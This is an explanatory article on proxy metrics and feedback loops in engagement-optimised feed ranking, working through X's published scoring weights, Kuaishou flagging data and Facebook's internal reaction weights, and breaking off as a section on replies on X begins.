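# Proxy metrics and feedback loops in engagement-optimised ranking systems

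## How a feed turns actions into a ranking

An engagement-optimised ranking system orders posts, videos or other items by how likely a particular person is to act on them. The home feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube work in roughly this way. Far more items are available than anyone could look at, so software picks a few dozen and orders them. *Engagement* means any recorded action on an item, such as a click, like, reply, share or time spent watching. The action counts whatever the person meant by it, so furious and grateful replies are both engagement.

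The *goal* of a ranking is what it is supposed to bring about, for example that people find what they see worth their time. Server logs record people's actions but not whether the goal was met, so engineers optimise a *proxy metric*, a quantity they can measure and use in place of the goal. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, the company's public description of its feed, gives the goal and the proxy close together. Meta wants people to see "content you enjoy and find interesting", and its models help select "content you're most likely to engage with".

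The commercial reason for the substitution is that ranking by predicted engagement raises *retention*, the tendency of people to keep returning to the service over weeks or months. According to an introduction by the Knight First Amendment Institute, companies tune feeds for session length, engagement and daily return visits because those numbers represent attention they can sell to advertisers.

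X has published the most detailed account of how a feed ranks posts. It released code for its "For You" feed in May 2026 without the most important numbers, then added them on 13 August. Kumari, in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, notes that X withheld the systems that use Grok, the AI model from its sister company xAI, to predict whether a post breaks the rules. Commenters under Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* also objected that outsiders can't check whether the published code is the code X runs. That objection stands, so everything below about X's code relies on X's own account.

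### Gathering candidates and predicting actions

When someone opens the feed, the server first fetches data about that viewer, mainly their recent actions and the accounts they follow. It then gathers candidates, the posts that might appear. X (2026) describes two main sources of candidates in its repository's README. A store called Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and returns the ones from accounts the viewer follows. A component called Phoenix searches for posts by everyone else, using two neural networks. One turns the viewer's history into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for each post. The posts whose numbers best match the viewer's become candidates.

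*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the August code, puts the pool at a few thousand posts, of which 50 remain after scoring and 35 are shown to the viewer. Before scoring, filters remove duplicates, posts past an age limit, posts the viewer has already seen, posts containing words the viewer has muted, and posts from accounts the viewer has blocked. A post that retrieval misses is never scored, however well it would have done.

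Phoenix's second job is to predict how the viewer will respond to each candidate post. A transformer (the type of neural network behind modern language models) takes the viewer's history and a candidate post and outputs a probability for each of many actions, such as liking the post, replying to it, reposting it, copying its link, muting its author or reporting it. The May README lists fifteen such predictions. By August there were about sixty, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, including some that are amounts rather than probabilities, such as the seconds a viewer will spend on the post (*dwell time*). The model scores each candidate independently of the others, which also lets X reuse a set of scores for three minutes if the viewer refreshes.

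Each of these predictions is for a single possible *impression*, meaning one showing of one item to one person. The same post can have a 10% chance of a like from one viewer and a 0.1% chance from another.

Facebook's system works in a similar way. One of the predictions in Meta's *Facebook Video AI system* is how likely a person is to hide a video, report it or ask to see less like it. The inputs include how often this person has dismissed videos before and how often people in general have dismissed this one. Past totals can therefore matter, but they are used to predict how one viewer will respond.

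### The weighted sum

Sixty predictions do not make an order. To get one, the system collapses them into a single number with a *scoring formula* (platforms also call it a value model):

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The formula multiplies each predicted action by a number, called its *weight*, and adds up the results. Likes, replies and shares have positive weights. *Negative feedback* means showing disapproval of an item through a report, block, mute, dislike or "not interested", and it has negative weights on X.

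*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports X's weights of 13 August 2026. The table below applies them to two posts that one viewer might see. The posts and probabilities are invented for illustration, and the table omits most of the sixty terms.

| Predicted action | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: adds | Post B: probability | Post B: adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
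| Like | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.0300 | 0.03 | 0.0150 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.004 | 0.0040 | 0.004 | 0.0040 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.004 | 0.0200 | 0.03 | 0.1500 |
| Copied link | 20 | 0.001 | 0.0200 | 0.001 | 0.0200 |
| Block | −31.2 | 0.00005 | −0.0016 | 0.0002 | −0.0062 |
| Not interested | −43.2 | 0.0004 | −0.0173 | 0.001 | −0.0432 |
| Mute | −58.8 | 0.00005 | −0.0029 | 0.0001 | −0.0059 |
| Report | −234 | 0.00002 | −0.0047 | 0.0001 | −0.0234 |
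| **Score** | | | **0.0475** | | **0.1103** |

Post B ranks higher by a factor of more than two. This viewer is half as likely to like it and five times as likely to report it, but much more likely to reply, and the reply term swamps the rest. Nothing in the sum depends on what the reply would say. (For original posts from people whom the viewer follows and who follow back, X raises the reply weight further still.)

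Each weight multiplies the probability that one particular viewer will take an action. The sum does not include the number of likes or reports the post has already collected. The largest number in the table, the 234 for reports, caused the most confusion. Within a day of the release, people were sharing the claim that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5), and on 14 August X's developers added a note to the code saying that this is wrong. Coverage that lists the weights as points "per action", as Social Media Today did, encourages this misreading.

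X's note also explains why the report weight is so large. According to Antipov, the average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. If an average post has a probability *p* of being liked, the like term adds 0.5*p* to its score, while the report term subtracts at most 234 × *p*/1000, or 0.234*p*, which is less than half as much. With a weight of −5, the report term would have almost no effect on the score.

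If the model predicts a 1% chance that a viewer will report a post, the report weight subtracts 2.34 from the post's score, over four times what a like predicted with certainty would add. This penalty is strong, but it applies only to that post in that viewer's feed.

The same reasoning undermines most rankings of "what the algorithm values". A weight reflects at least two things: how much X values an action, and a correction for how rare the action is. Copying a link has 40 times the weight of a like, but it adds less to Post A's score because hardly anyone copies links. Finding out which action affects a feed's ranking most would require the typical probabilities as well as the weights. The repository includes synthetic data and small configurations for experiments, but not the histories of real viewers.

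The August configuration gives a weight of 0 to the yes-or-no prediction that someone will linger on a post, and 0.004 to each predicted second of dwell time. At that weight, 125 predicted seconds add as much to the score as a like predicted with certainty. Dwell time can still make up a fair share of the score, because every impression lasts some amount of time, whereas most produce no like.

### Weights change

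Twitter, now X, published a set of weights once before, in April 2023. PostEverywhere, a vendor of posting software, lists them as 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply, −74 for negative feedback other than reports and −369 for a report. *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, cites Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, as saying that a reply was worth 27 retweets, which would make its weight 27. The most likely explanation is that the two figures were correct on different days. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* says that Twitter had already updated the file once since the release, and warns that platforms often adjust such weights.

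According to PostEverywhere's list, the weight of a reply fell from 27 times that of a like in 2023 to 10 times in August 2026, and the weight of a report fell from 738 times to 468. The lower weight for reports doesn't necessarily mean that X now tolerates more of what people report, because the two formulas have different sets of terms and use probabilities from different models.

The August numbers may already be out of date. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a commentator's AI-assisted reading of later releases, reports that the weight for "not interested" went in steps from −43.2 to −55.72, and the weight for a like from 0.5 to 0.708. Nobody seems to have confirmed this reading. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of the feed, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number would leave the order unchanged. Mick presents the change as a harsher penalty, but the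 penalty shrank from about 86 times the weight of a like to about 79 times. It did grow relative to the weight for a copied link, which is still 20 in Mick's account.

### After the sum

The weighted sum is not the last word. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* traces several adjustments that the August code makes to it:

- If the negative terms outweigh the positive ones, the code squeezes the score into a thin band just above zero. Such posts keep their order among themselves and land below everything else.
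- One post from a small account (under 1,000 followers and under 1,000 impressions) can get a lift to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place, so that new posts get some exposure from which the system can learn.
- Repeated posts by one author lose score. The first keeps all of it, the second 62.5%, the third 43.75%, the fourth about 34%. The series fits the rule 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ, where *n* is the number of that author's posts already ranked above, so it never falls below a quarter.
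- Posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow keep 75% of their score. So do replies and reposts from accounts the viewer does follow.
- A last step rearranges the top of the list so that near-identical posts don't crowd it.

The cuts for repeated authors and for strangers are mild cases of *demotion*, the deliberate lowering of an item's score or reach without removing it. Platforms use stronger demotions against material they consider harmful. On X, much of this happens in a separate visibility system, which uses labels such as "spam" or "hateful" to allow a post, put it behind a warning screen or drop it. The rules are stricter for strangers' posts. A post with certain spam labels stays visible to the author's followers but disappears from everyone else's recommendations. Antipov suggests this would explain why some authors see steady reactions from regular readers while reactions from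 new readers suddenly stop. X selects 50 posts to show 35 because it expects this stage to remove some.

Facebook also demotes posts, but it says less about how it does so. Meta's *Ranking and Content* states that the company purposely limits what it discloses about the signals that identify problematic content, to keep bad actors from exploiting them. X gives much the same reason for withholding its Grok-based classifiers. So on both platforms, the public knows more about how a post earns its score than about how it later loses reach.

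Users can also change scores directly. On Facebook, pressing "Show more" or "Show less" on a post temporarily raises or lowers its ranking score and the scores of similar posts. Reporting a post on X, by contrast, mostly affects ranking by changing later predictions.

### Learning from the log

Those later predictions come from recorded behaviour, which feeds back into the system in two ways. The faster way is through the viewer's history, which Phoenix takes as input. What someone liked or replied to this morning can change what they see this afternoon, even if the model stays the same.

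The slower route is training. The system logs who saw which item and what they did next, and engineers adjust the model until its predicted probabilities match these records. If viewers with a certain kind of history replied to a certain kind of post 3% of the time, a well-trained model will predict a reply probability of about 3% for the next such pair. Retraining on fresh logs keeps the model up to date with new topics and habits. Because the training examples come from these logs, they include only impressions that the system, or an earlier version of it, selected.

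Preferences can enter a feed this way without anyone writing them down. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, reports that older releases of X's code contained some explicit preferences, whereas the current model has learned from likes, replies and retweets what tends to draw attention. The institute also argues that this favours populist and right-wing material. Reading the code cannot settle that, because any such tilt would be in the trained model and its data.

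X's comments in the code, as Antipov summarises them, indicate that negative feedback, such as a user's report, mainly affects what the system recommends to people with similar behaviour, and that it counts for ranking only if the post reached the person in their home feed. A group that shares a link to a post in a chat and reports it en masse should therefore have little effect on its rank. Social Media Today says that the penalties apply only to the viewer who objected, which doesn't fit X's comments. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that coordinated reports could still influence training, moderation or other systems outside the formula, so the code doesn't show that such reports are harmless to the post's author.

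### Four levels of objective

Saying that a platform "optimises for engagement" can mean four things, because a metric can serve as an objective at four levels.

The *company target* is the number executives use to judge the whole service. X appears to track one called user active seconds. In October 2026 Elon Musk claimed it was reaching new highs almost daily, though IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* points out that nobody has independently verified his chart.

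A *team target* is narrower. The team that runs the feed might have a quarter to raise the number of sessions per person while another team works on reducing spam, and the two targets can conflict.

The *launch test* is the experiment that decides whether a change ships. Engineers give the new version to a random group of people, keep another group on the old one, and compare a few metrics. X's code contains many traces of these tests. Some parameters of the boost for new authors depend on the experimental group, and one function can sort pairs of post and viewer into a hundred fixed buckets so that engineers can withhold a set percentage of the pairs.

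The *scoring formula* is the lowest level, and the only one applied to every item in every feed. It contains the weights, which are usually chosen by launch test. A team tries a higher weight for replies, for example, and keeps it if the team's or the company's metric goes up. A reply weight of 5 may therefore mean only that feeds built with that weight did better on a higher-level metric in some experiment, not that anybody believes a reply is worth ten likes.

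Confusing the scoring formula with the company's target leads to bad inferences in both directions. Social Media Today concluded from the weight of 20 on copied links that X is primarily focused on driving shares. The opposite mistake is to assume that if a company's target is time or retention, its formula must consist of little else. Musk announced in October a model that better predicts how long people view a post and another that finds posts they will read to the end. Both bring the predictions closer to a target measured in seconds, but X has not said how much weight either will get.

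## How a report or dislike can raise an item's score

In both sets of weights that X has published, in 2023 and 2026, a report lowers a post's score. Facebook and others disclose much less, so outsiders can't rule out an exception, but the published formulas don't support the literal claim that reporting a post boosts it.

Disapproval can still help an item in three less direct ways. A ranking system may count all reactions together, so that an objection counts as activity. People who dislike an item may also watch it to the end or argue in the replies, and those actions carry positive weights. Finally, people report items so rarely that the predicted chance of a report is often too small to change the order.

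### Objections that count as activity

The simplest popularity ranking orders items by their total number of interactions. Suppose a site ranks videos this way, and one video has 400 likes and 100 comments. If 300 people then press "dislike", the total rises from 500 to 800 and the video climbs the list, because the site counts a dislike the same as a like.

X's formula keeps likes and reports in separate terms, but each term still pools different reactions. A single reply term covers thanks, questions, corrections and insults. The copied-link term covers both sending a post to a friend to recommend it and sending it to complain about it.

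The 2023 formula combined a wider range of responses under single weights. In PostEverywhere's list, a term with a weight of 12 covered people who opened an author's profile and then liked or replied to a post. Another, with a weight of 11, covered people who opened the conversation under a post and did either. The largest weight, 75, went to a reply that the post's author then engaged with, which could be a friendly exchange or a quarrel. In *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a walkthrough of that formula, a 1% chance of such an exchange added 0.75 to a score, while a 20% chance of a like added 0.10. By the same arithmetic, a 5% chance of a quarrel with the author would have cancelled a 1% chance of a report.

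X may since have limited which posts can gain rank from predicted replies. In a later release of the code, Mick found labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to X's description, predicted replies to a post with the reply label don't count towards its rank in the home feed. Mick couldn't confirm that the change is live, because the final switch isn't in the public code. Even if it is live, predicted replies would presumably still count for a post that draws a hundred corrections without asking for any.

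The same release contains a blunter penalty, which X has built but not turned on. A stranger's post would lose 70% of its score if its reposts exceeded 7% of its likes, or if it drew an abnormally high number of link clicks. The code's name for this pattern is "negativity". X seems to think that an unusual mix of actions can reveal disapproval that no single action does, though a useful public warning might also get many reposts and few likes.

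### What people do around a report

Someone who reports a post has often looked at it for a while first. They may have watched a video to the end to be sure of what it shows, or opened the comments to see whether anyone else objected. The ranking system predicts each of these actions separately and gives each prediction its own weight.

If a viewer is certain to report a post, the report lowers the post's score by 234. Suppose the same viewer is also certain to like the post, repost it, reply to it, quote it, send it by direct message and copy its link. Using the weights of 5 each for quotes and direct messages given in Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral*, those six actions add 36.5 to the score, far too little to offset the report.

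For each person who reports a provocative post, many more may stop to read it or argue, and these more common actions can outweigh the report. A report has about 47 times the weight of a reply (234 versus 5), so the reply term outweighs the report term whenever the model predicts that a viewer is more than about 47 times as likely to reply as to report.

Predicted dwell time can also offset the risk of a report. At 0.004 per second, ten extra seconds add 0.04, enough to offset a 1 in 5,850 chance of a report. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that this is only arithmetic on the coefficients, because the contribution in a real feed also depends on how the model scales its predictions. In Mick's reading of the later release, a click on a post is worth 0.274 and staying for at least ten seconds adds 0.385. Together they are worth nearly as much as a like, which had risen to 0.708 by then. Opening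 the author's profile, often mentioned alongside these signals, had a weight of 0 in the August configuration. In 2023 it counted only if a like or a reply followed.

In 2023, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, welcomed the fact that Twitter's formula didn't appear to use predictions of whether someone would pause on a tweet. He argued that ranking by such involuntary actions would amplify trashy content that people can't help staring at but would never choose to share. The formula did already reward staying in a conversation for two minutes, with a weight of 10. X has since added dwell time, and its October 2026 changes further favour posts that people read to the end. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* objects that an outrageous claim or an argument may hold attention just as well as a useful explanation.

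That argument is about incentives, and direct measurements are harder to find. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes research in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* which found that X's feed prioritises engagement. According to the outlet, X learns what people hate and shows them more of it. We would expect this if hostile attention raised an item's score, but it doesn't isolate the contribution of replies, clicks or dwell time.

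A report can also have effects that reduce a post's visibility. Zhang, Montague and Jhaver (2023), in *Cleaning Up the Streets*, note that X automatically blocks an account for the user who flags it. Blocks carry a separate negative weight, so one report might lower two sets of predictions if X trains on these automatic blocks as it does on deliberate ones. A report can also start a review by moderators, who may remove the post whatever its score.

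### Two posts compared

The table shows how a post can draw a lot of disapproval and still score highly. It compares a holiday photo that people like but rarely discuss with a disputed claim that few people like and many want to argue with. The scores apply X's August 2026 weights to invented probabilities for one viewer and leave out every action not listed.

| Predicted action | Weight | Photo: probability | Photo: adds | Claim: probability | Claim: adds |
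|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 5% | 0.025 | 1% | 0.005 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.2% | 0.010 | 3% | 0.150 |
| Report | −234 | 0% | 0 | 0.03% | −0.070 |
| **Score** | | | **0.035** | | **0.085** |

The claim ranks above the photo even if every reply to it would be an objection. Without the report term, the claim scores 0.155. The two scores are equal when the report term removes 0.12, which happens when the predicted chance of a report is 0.12 divided by 234, or about 0.051%. The photo ranks above the claim only when the model puts that chance above roughly 1 in 1,950.

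That is a high bar because reports are rare. On X, they are over a thousand times rarer than likes, so if the average post had a 3% chance of a like, its chance of a report would be below 0.003%. The claim in the table would then be at least ten times as likely as the average post to be reported, and would still rank first. To lose first place, it would have to be at least 17 times as likely.

Changing the assumptions moves the break-even point a good deal:

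- If the viewer follows the author of the photo but not the author of the claim, the claim keeps 75% of its score. It still leads, by 0.064 to 0.035.
- If both are original posts by people whom the viewer follows and who follow back, the reply weight rises from 5 to 20. The claim then leads by 0.535 to 0.065, and the chance of a report would have to exceed about 1 in 430 to reverse the order.
- With the later like weight of 0.708, and assuming the reply weight is still 5, the claim leads by 0.087 to 0.045. The break-even point is about 1 in 2,100.
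- If the claim carries the label that removes reply credit, and the label works as X describes, the score falls to −0.065. X would then rank the claim below every post with a positive score.
- A prediction that the viewer will press "not interested", at −43.2, can do what the report term failed to do. Added to the 0.03% chance of a report, a chance of about 1 in 870 is enough to close the original gap.

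The negative weights can reorder a feed even when the predicted probability of negative feedback is quite low. But they depend on a model that can tell which viewers would object to which posts, and the model has far fewer examples of negative feedback to learn from than of likes or replies.

### Why rarity weakens negative feedback

The large weight on reports partly offsets their rarity. According to Twitter's 2023 documentation, as quoted in *Engagement Weight Calculator*, engineers originally chose the weights so that each predicted action would contribute nearly equally to the average score, and later tuned them.

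Even if every action contributed equally to the score, approval would outweigh disapproval, because PostEverywhere's list for 2023 has eight actions with positive weights and two with negative ones. If each contributed one unit to an average post's score, the positive actions would add eight and the negative ones would subtract two. A platform could offset this by making the negative weights larger still, but that would be a separate decision, and the original rule gave no reason for it.

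Estimation is the harder problem because reports are rare. Suppose a feed shows one kind of post 10,000 times, and people reply 3% of the time and report 0.03% of the time, giving about 300 replies and 3 reports. Chance typically shifts the reply count by about 17, or 6%, and the report count by about 1.7, or nearly 60%. Engineers would need about a million impressions to estimate the report rate with the same relative precision as the reply rate.

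Real models do better than this because they combine evidence from many posts and people. But where evidence is thin, training tends to pull predictions towards the overall average. The predicted chance of a report is then a little too high for an inoffensive post and, more harmfully, too low for a post that a particular viewer would find vile. In the example above, if the viewer's real chance of reporting the claim were 0.06%, an accurate prediction would drop its score to 0.015, well below the photo. A model that predicted 0.03% would still put the claim first. Multiplying by a bigger weight can't fix this, because it enlarges the error along with the estimate.

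People often dislike a post and scroll on without reporting it, muting it or marking it "not interested". The post may get less credit for dwell time, but the log looks much as it would if they hadn't been paying attention.

In *USM*, a paper by TikTok staff, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024) attribute the shortage of negative feedback partly to the limited visibility of the options for giving it, and say that recommendation algorithms tend to rely on positive signals as a result. TikTok's ranking stage also uses a sum of predicted actions, so a missing objection is left out of the total. They offer this explanation as background to their own proposal and don't measure how much difference more visible buttons would make, but they are well placed to know how their system treats scarce signals.

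Reporting also takes effort. Zhang and colleagues interviewed 25 people who had recently flagged something on social media, most of them from marginalised groups. Flagging typically meant working through several screens and fitting the complaint into one of the platform's categories. Interviewees described the mental effort and their worries about privacy, and few could tell what happened afterwards. On YouTube, for example, people who flag a video get a thank-you message and hear nothing more. The interviews help explain why someone might not report something, but they can't show how many people give up, because the study recruited only people who had flagged.

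### Flags and watch time on Kuaishou

In *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025) analysed an unusually detailed dataset on what people watch and object to on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with more than 300 million daily users. They know of no other public dataset with such explicit negative feedback from individual users. Their analysis covers 7,601 people and 56 million interactions with about 10 million short videos from 8 April to 8 May 2022. It was groundwork for a method of limiting unwanted recommendations.

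De Toni and colleagues treated a video as reported if the viewer pressed either "Do not recommend" or "Report" (both are called flagging here). This groups viewers who are bored with dance clips together with viewers who have seen something dangerous, though the researchers describe these as different kinds of complaint. Their advantage over most research is that they had a record of explicit objections. Many studies have to treat a low rating or a skipped song as a sign that the item was unwanted.

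For every viewing, De Toni and colleagues divided the time watched by the length of the video, then compared flagged and unflagged videos. The two distributions look much the same, with one peak near zero, where people skipped the video almost at once, and another near the full length. They conclude that maximising engagement doesn't imply providing less harmful videos. The comparison is visual, with no statistical test reported, so it can't exclude small differences. But it suggests that a ranking based on the share of a video watched would poorly distinguish flagged videos from unflagged ones.

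De Toni and colleagues also propose that very short viewing could be an early warning of unwanted content. Their own comparison weakens this proposal, because if flagged and unflagged videos have the same peak near zero, a quick skip does little to predict whether a video would be flagged. It might still reflect milder dislike that never leads to a flag, but that can't be confirmed from the flags.

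When Kuaishou showed users a video for the second time, viewings that ended in a flag lasted about as long as those that didn't, so a formula that rewards seconds watched would credit both about equally. Some users flagged a video only on this second viewing. They watched for 0.5 seconds on average the first time and 10.7 seconds the second. De Toni and colleagues suggest that people may examine undesirable content more thoroughly before they report it. However, average viewing also rose from 2.7 to 10.5 seconds for repeated videos that nobody flagged on either occasion, so the longer second viewing isn't peculiar to flagging. Finding the button, which takes several taps, may also account for some of the time before a flag.

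The data also put numbers on how rarely people object:

| Share of videos seen that the user flagged | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Under 0.1% | 60.1% |
| 0.1% to under 0.3% | 25.1% |
| 0.3% to under 1% | 10.9% |
| 1% or more | 3.9% |

More than 95% of these users flagged under 1% of what they saw. The median user watched 4,623 videos in the month, so a user who watched that many and flagged fewer than 1 in 1,000 would have given the system at most four flags to learn from. These were also the more vocal users, because De Toni and colleagues excluded everyone who gave no negative feedback during the month, about 71% of the original sample.

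Kuaishou sometimes recommended videos to users who had already flagged them. About 8% of the users analysed, or a little over 2% of the original sample, saw at least one video again after flagging it. Only 2.6% of all the videos people watched were repeats, and about 1 in 1,000 of those repeats was a video the same person had already flagged. De Toni and colleagues take this as evidence that Kuaishou recommends undesired content despite explicit feedback.

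The dataset doesn't show whether the flags affected ranking, because it contains neither Kuaishou's ranking scores nor the order in which it recommended videos. A flag might have lowered a video's score too little to stop it being shown again, or it might have played no part in that decision. The repeats are not evidence that a flag raised a video's score.

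## Angry reactions and objecting replies on Facebook and X

The Facebook and X cases reveal more than the Kuaishou data about how ranking systems treat people's objections. Leaked internal documents from Facebook show how much weight the ranking gave an angry reaction, what staff learned about the posts that drew it, and how the company eventually cut the weight to zero. On X, outside researchers found that replies were associated with posts that clash with people's values, and a former X executive then said publicly that angry replies had led to people being shown more of what angered them.

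### Facebook's points for interaction

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, copied more than 1,300 internal documents and disclosed them in 2021 to US regulators and, with redactions, to Congress. Nearly everything outsiders know about this case comes from those documents and press reports on them. The Christian Science Monitor's *Does Facebook reward outrage* quotes Mark Zuckerberg replying that critics were using the leaks selectively to paint a false picture of the company. The documents are good evidence of what Facebook's staff measured and argued about, but weaker evidence of how much harm the angry reaction did, because press reports on them rarely give the size of an effect.

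Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook declined through 2017, and *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes a fear inside the company that people might eventually stop using Facebook. The company responded in January 2018 by announcing a metric called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). Zuckerberg presented it as a way to strengthen bonds between people, even if they spent somewhat less time on the site.

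MSI gave points to each interaction. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, lists the values from an internal note of December 2017:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, including "love" and "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it had at least about five different words. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. The people running the feed used the total, MSI, as their target and measure of success, and a scoring formula based on it ordered the feed to produce as many points as possible.

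An angry face earned the same five points as a heart, and a long insult earned the same thirty as a long thank-you.

Facebook based these values partly on a survey of more than 69,000 people in five countries, which asked what kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also ran experiments that gave some posts slightly more likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write after getting each kind of feedback. Both methods concerned the people exchanging the feedback, and neither measured whether a third person would be glad to see the post that attracted it. Jenna Burrell, of the research group Data & Society, raised a similar objection, telling Metz that the note doesn't mention asking users about the content of posts or comments. An emoji may be worth five likes to someone who has just posted a wedding photo, but that doesn't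 justify showing more people a stranger's post because it made someone furious.

In late 2017, at least one Facebook employee asked on an internal message board whether the fivefold weight on emoji reactions would fill the feed with controversial posts. The employee reasoned that a post about buying a coffee gets a few likes, while a shocking political headline gets angry faces. Colleagues answered that it was possible, but that the company was working hard not to promote engagement bait. Nieman Lab (2021), a Harvard publication about journalism, describes the employee's warning in its summary of the Washington Post's October 2021 report on the weights.

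MSI worked by the company's usual measures. According to Hagey and Horwitz, it slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. But when Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many said the quality of their feeds had declined.

### What staff learned about posts that made people angry

An early complaint came from Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, who emailed Facebook in autumn 2018 about a BuzzFeed post on things that white people are guilty of saying. The post had 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, but many of the commenters were criticising BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with each other about race. If all the comments had counted as significant, they alone would have earned as many points as 480,000 likes between people with the same ties. Peretti had a stake in the matter because BuzzFeed's traffic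 had dropped 13% in the first half of the year, but the post he complained about had done very well for BuzzFeed.

In a November 2018 memo, a Facebook researcher reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they drew more negative comments, and that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed to other popular publishers. There could be more than one reason for this correlation. People may click to see what commenters are objecting to, or the headlines that attract clicks may also attract insults. Either would give publishers a reason to write more such headlines.

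Political parties told Facebook that they had already adapted to the new formula. One Polish party's social media team estimated that it had shifted their posts from half negative to 80% negative, and parties in Spain said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These are self-reports from people with an interest in blaming an algorithm for their own attacks, though a party gains little by admitting that 80% of its posts are negative. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a count by the risk-protection firm Constella Intelligence, in which insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months. This is much weaker evidence because the count starts at the time of the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017, before MSI existed.

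In November 2019 researchers found that "angry", "haha" and "wow" reactions were more frequent on political misinformation, low-quality news, toxic posts and anti-vaccine content than on other posts about politics and health. In July 2020 they found that the more "haha" reactions a political post had, the less its viewers considered it trustworthy, important or good for their community. "Haha" was also the most common reaction to political posts, so anger may not have been the largest part of the problem.

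Zuckerberg once told a user who wanted a "dislike" button to use the angry face instead. In December 2019, a researcher pointed out that anyone who did so gave the post four times the weight of a like, which signalled to the ranking system that they wanted more posts of the same kind.

Reason (2021) objected that coverage of the leaks had left out the "love" reaction, which had the same raised weight and drew 11 billion clicks a week, against 429 million for "angry". On those figures, "love" contributed about 25 times as many points, which is good reason to doubt that Facebook set out to reward anger in particular. But it doesn't refute what the researchers found, because the points go to individual posts. A false story that drew 1,000 "angry" reactions earned 5,000 points from them. "Love" reactions did raise competing posts, but the false story still did better than if the same 1,000 people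 had merely liked it.

### From five points to zero

Facebook took nearly three years to stop rewarding the angry reaction. The leaked documents support this sequence:

| Date | "Angry" | Other emoji reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2018 | 5 | 5 |
| December 2019 | 4 | Apparently 4 |
| Before the last change in 2020 | 1.5 | Apparently 1.5 |
| About 1 October 2020 | 0 | "Love" and "care" 2; "haha", "wow" and "sorry" 1 |

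The entries marked "apparently" rest on Metz's report that all reactions still had equal weight in December 2019, and on a January 2020 decision to lower their weights together. That decision was probably the cut to 1.5 points. A researcher attributed it to caution about judging the value of different emotions. Facebook therefore continued to reward anger as much as love.

The July 2020 proposal finally gave the reactions separate weights. Its drafters had considered 0 and 0.5 for "angry" and asked the communications department which would be easier to defend in public. Facebook approved the overhaul in September and planned to introduce it around 1 October. Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* reports that "love" and "sad" kept elevated weights. The internal announcement gave "sorry" the same weight as a like, so the two accounts conflict if "sorry" was the company's name for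 "sad".

The announcement also told staff that they probably wouldn't need to restate their goals unless the metric jumped a lot. Because MSI was a target, lowering a weight also lowered the recorded performance of anyone trying to raise MSI, even if nothing in the feed changed.

Facebook had other corrections available. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself* (Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues) lists a launch notice titled "Using p(anger) to Reduce the Impact Angry Reactions Have on Ranking Levers". Here, p(anger) presumably means the predicted probability of an angry reaction. If so, Facebook had begun using that prediction to limit how high posts ranked.

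To demote posts that its systems classified as bad, Facebook cut their scores in half. Nieman Lab relays the Washington Post's finding that this failed for some of the highest-scoring posts. A few had scores as high as a billion, and half that was still enough to reach the top of someone's feed.

The formula also rewarded reshares and comments, and Facebook was slower to change that. One component raised a post's score if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to share it or comment on it. Early tests showed that reducing this component for political and health posts helped limit false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending it to other subjects. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but wouldn't launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact", meaning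 a significant loss on the metric the change was meant to correct.

### What happened after the change

After Facebook set the angry reaction's weight to zero, its data scientists found that people saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence. Nieman Lab, again following the Post, adds that people were as active on Facebook as before. If so, the weight had been spreading these posts without increasing activity.

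But the overhaul also altered the weights of the other reactions and stopped counting some comments, such as deleted and single-character ones, so the improvement can't be credited to the change in the angry reaction's weight alone. Without the size of the effect, it's hard to tell whether the improvement was large or barely measurable.

The fix also left posts with the credit they got from angry comments. Suppose someone in 2018 pressed the angry face and wrote "this is a disgraceful lie" underneath. Before the multiplier for closeness, the post would have received 30 points for the comment and five for the reaction. If the weight for comments stayed the same, setting the angry reaction to zero removed only the five. Facebook moved towards reducing the credit for comments in August 2021, when it announced wider tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share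 political posts.

### Replies and stated values on X

Facebook records angry reactions as a distinct type, whereas X's reply term combines all replies, including objections. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examines how this might affect people's feeds.

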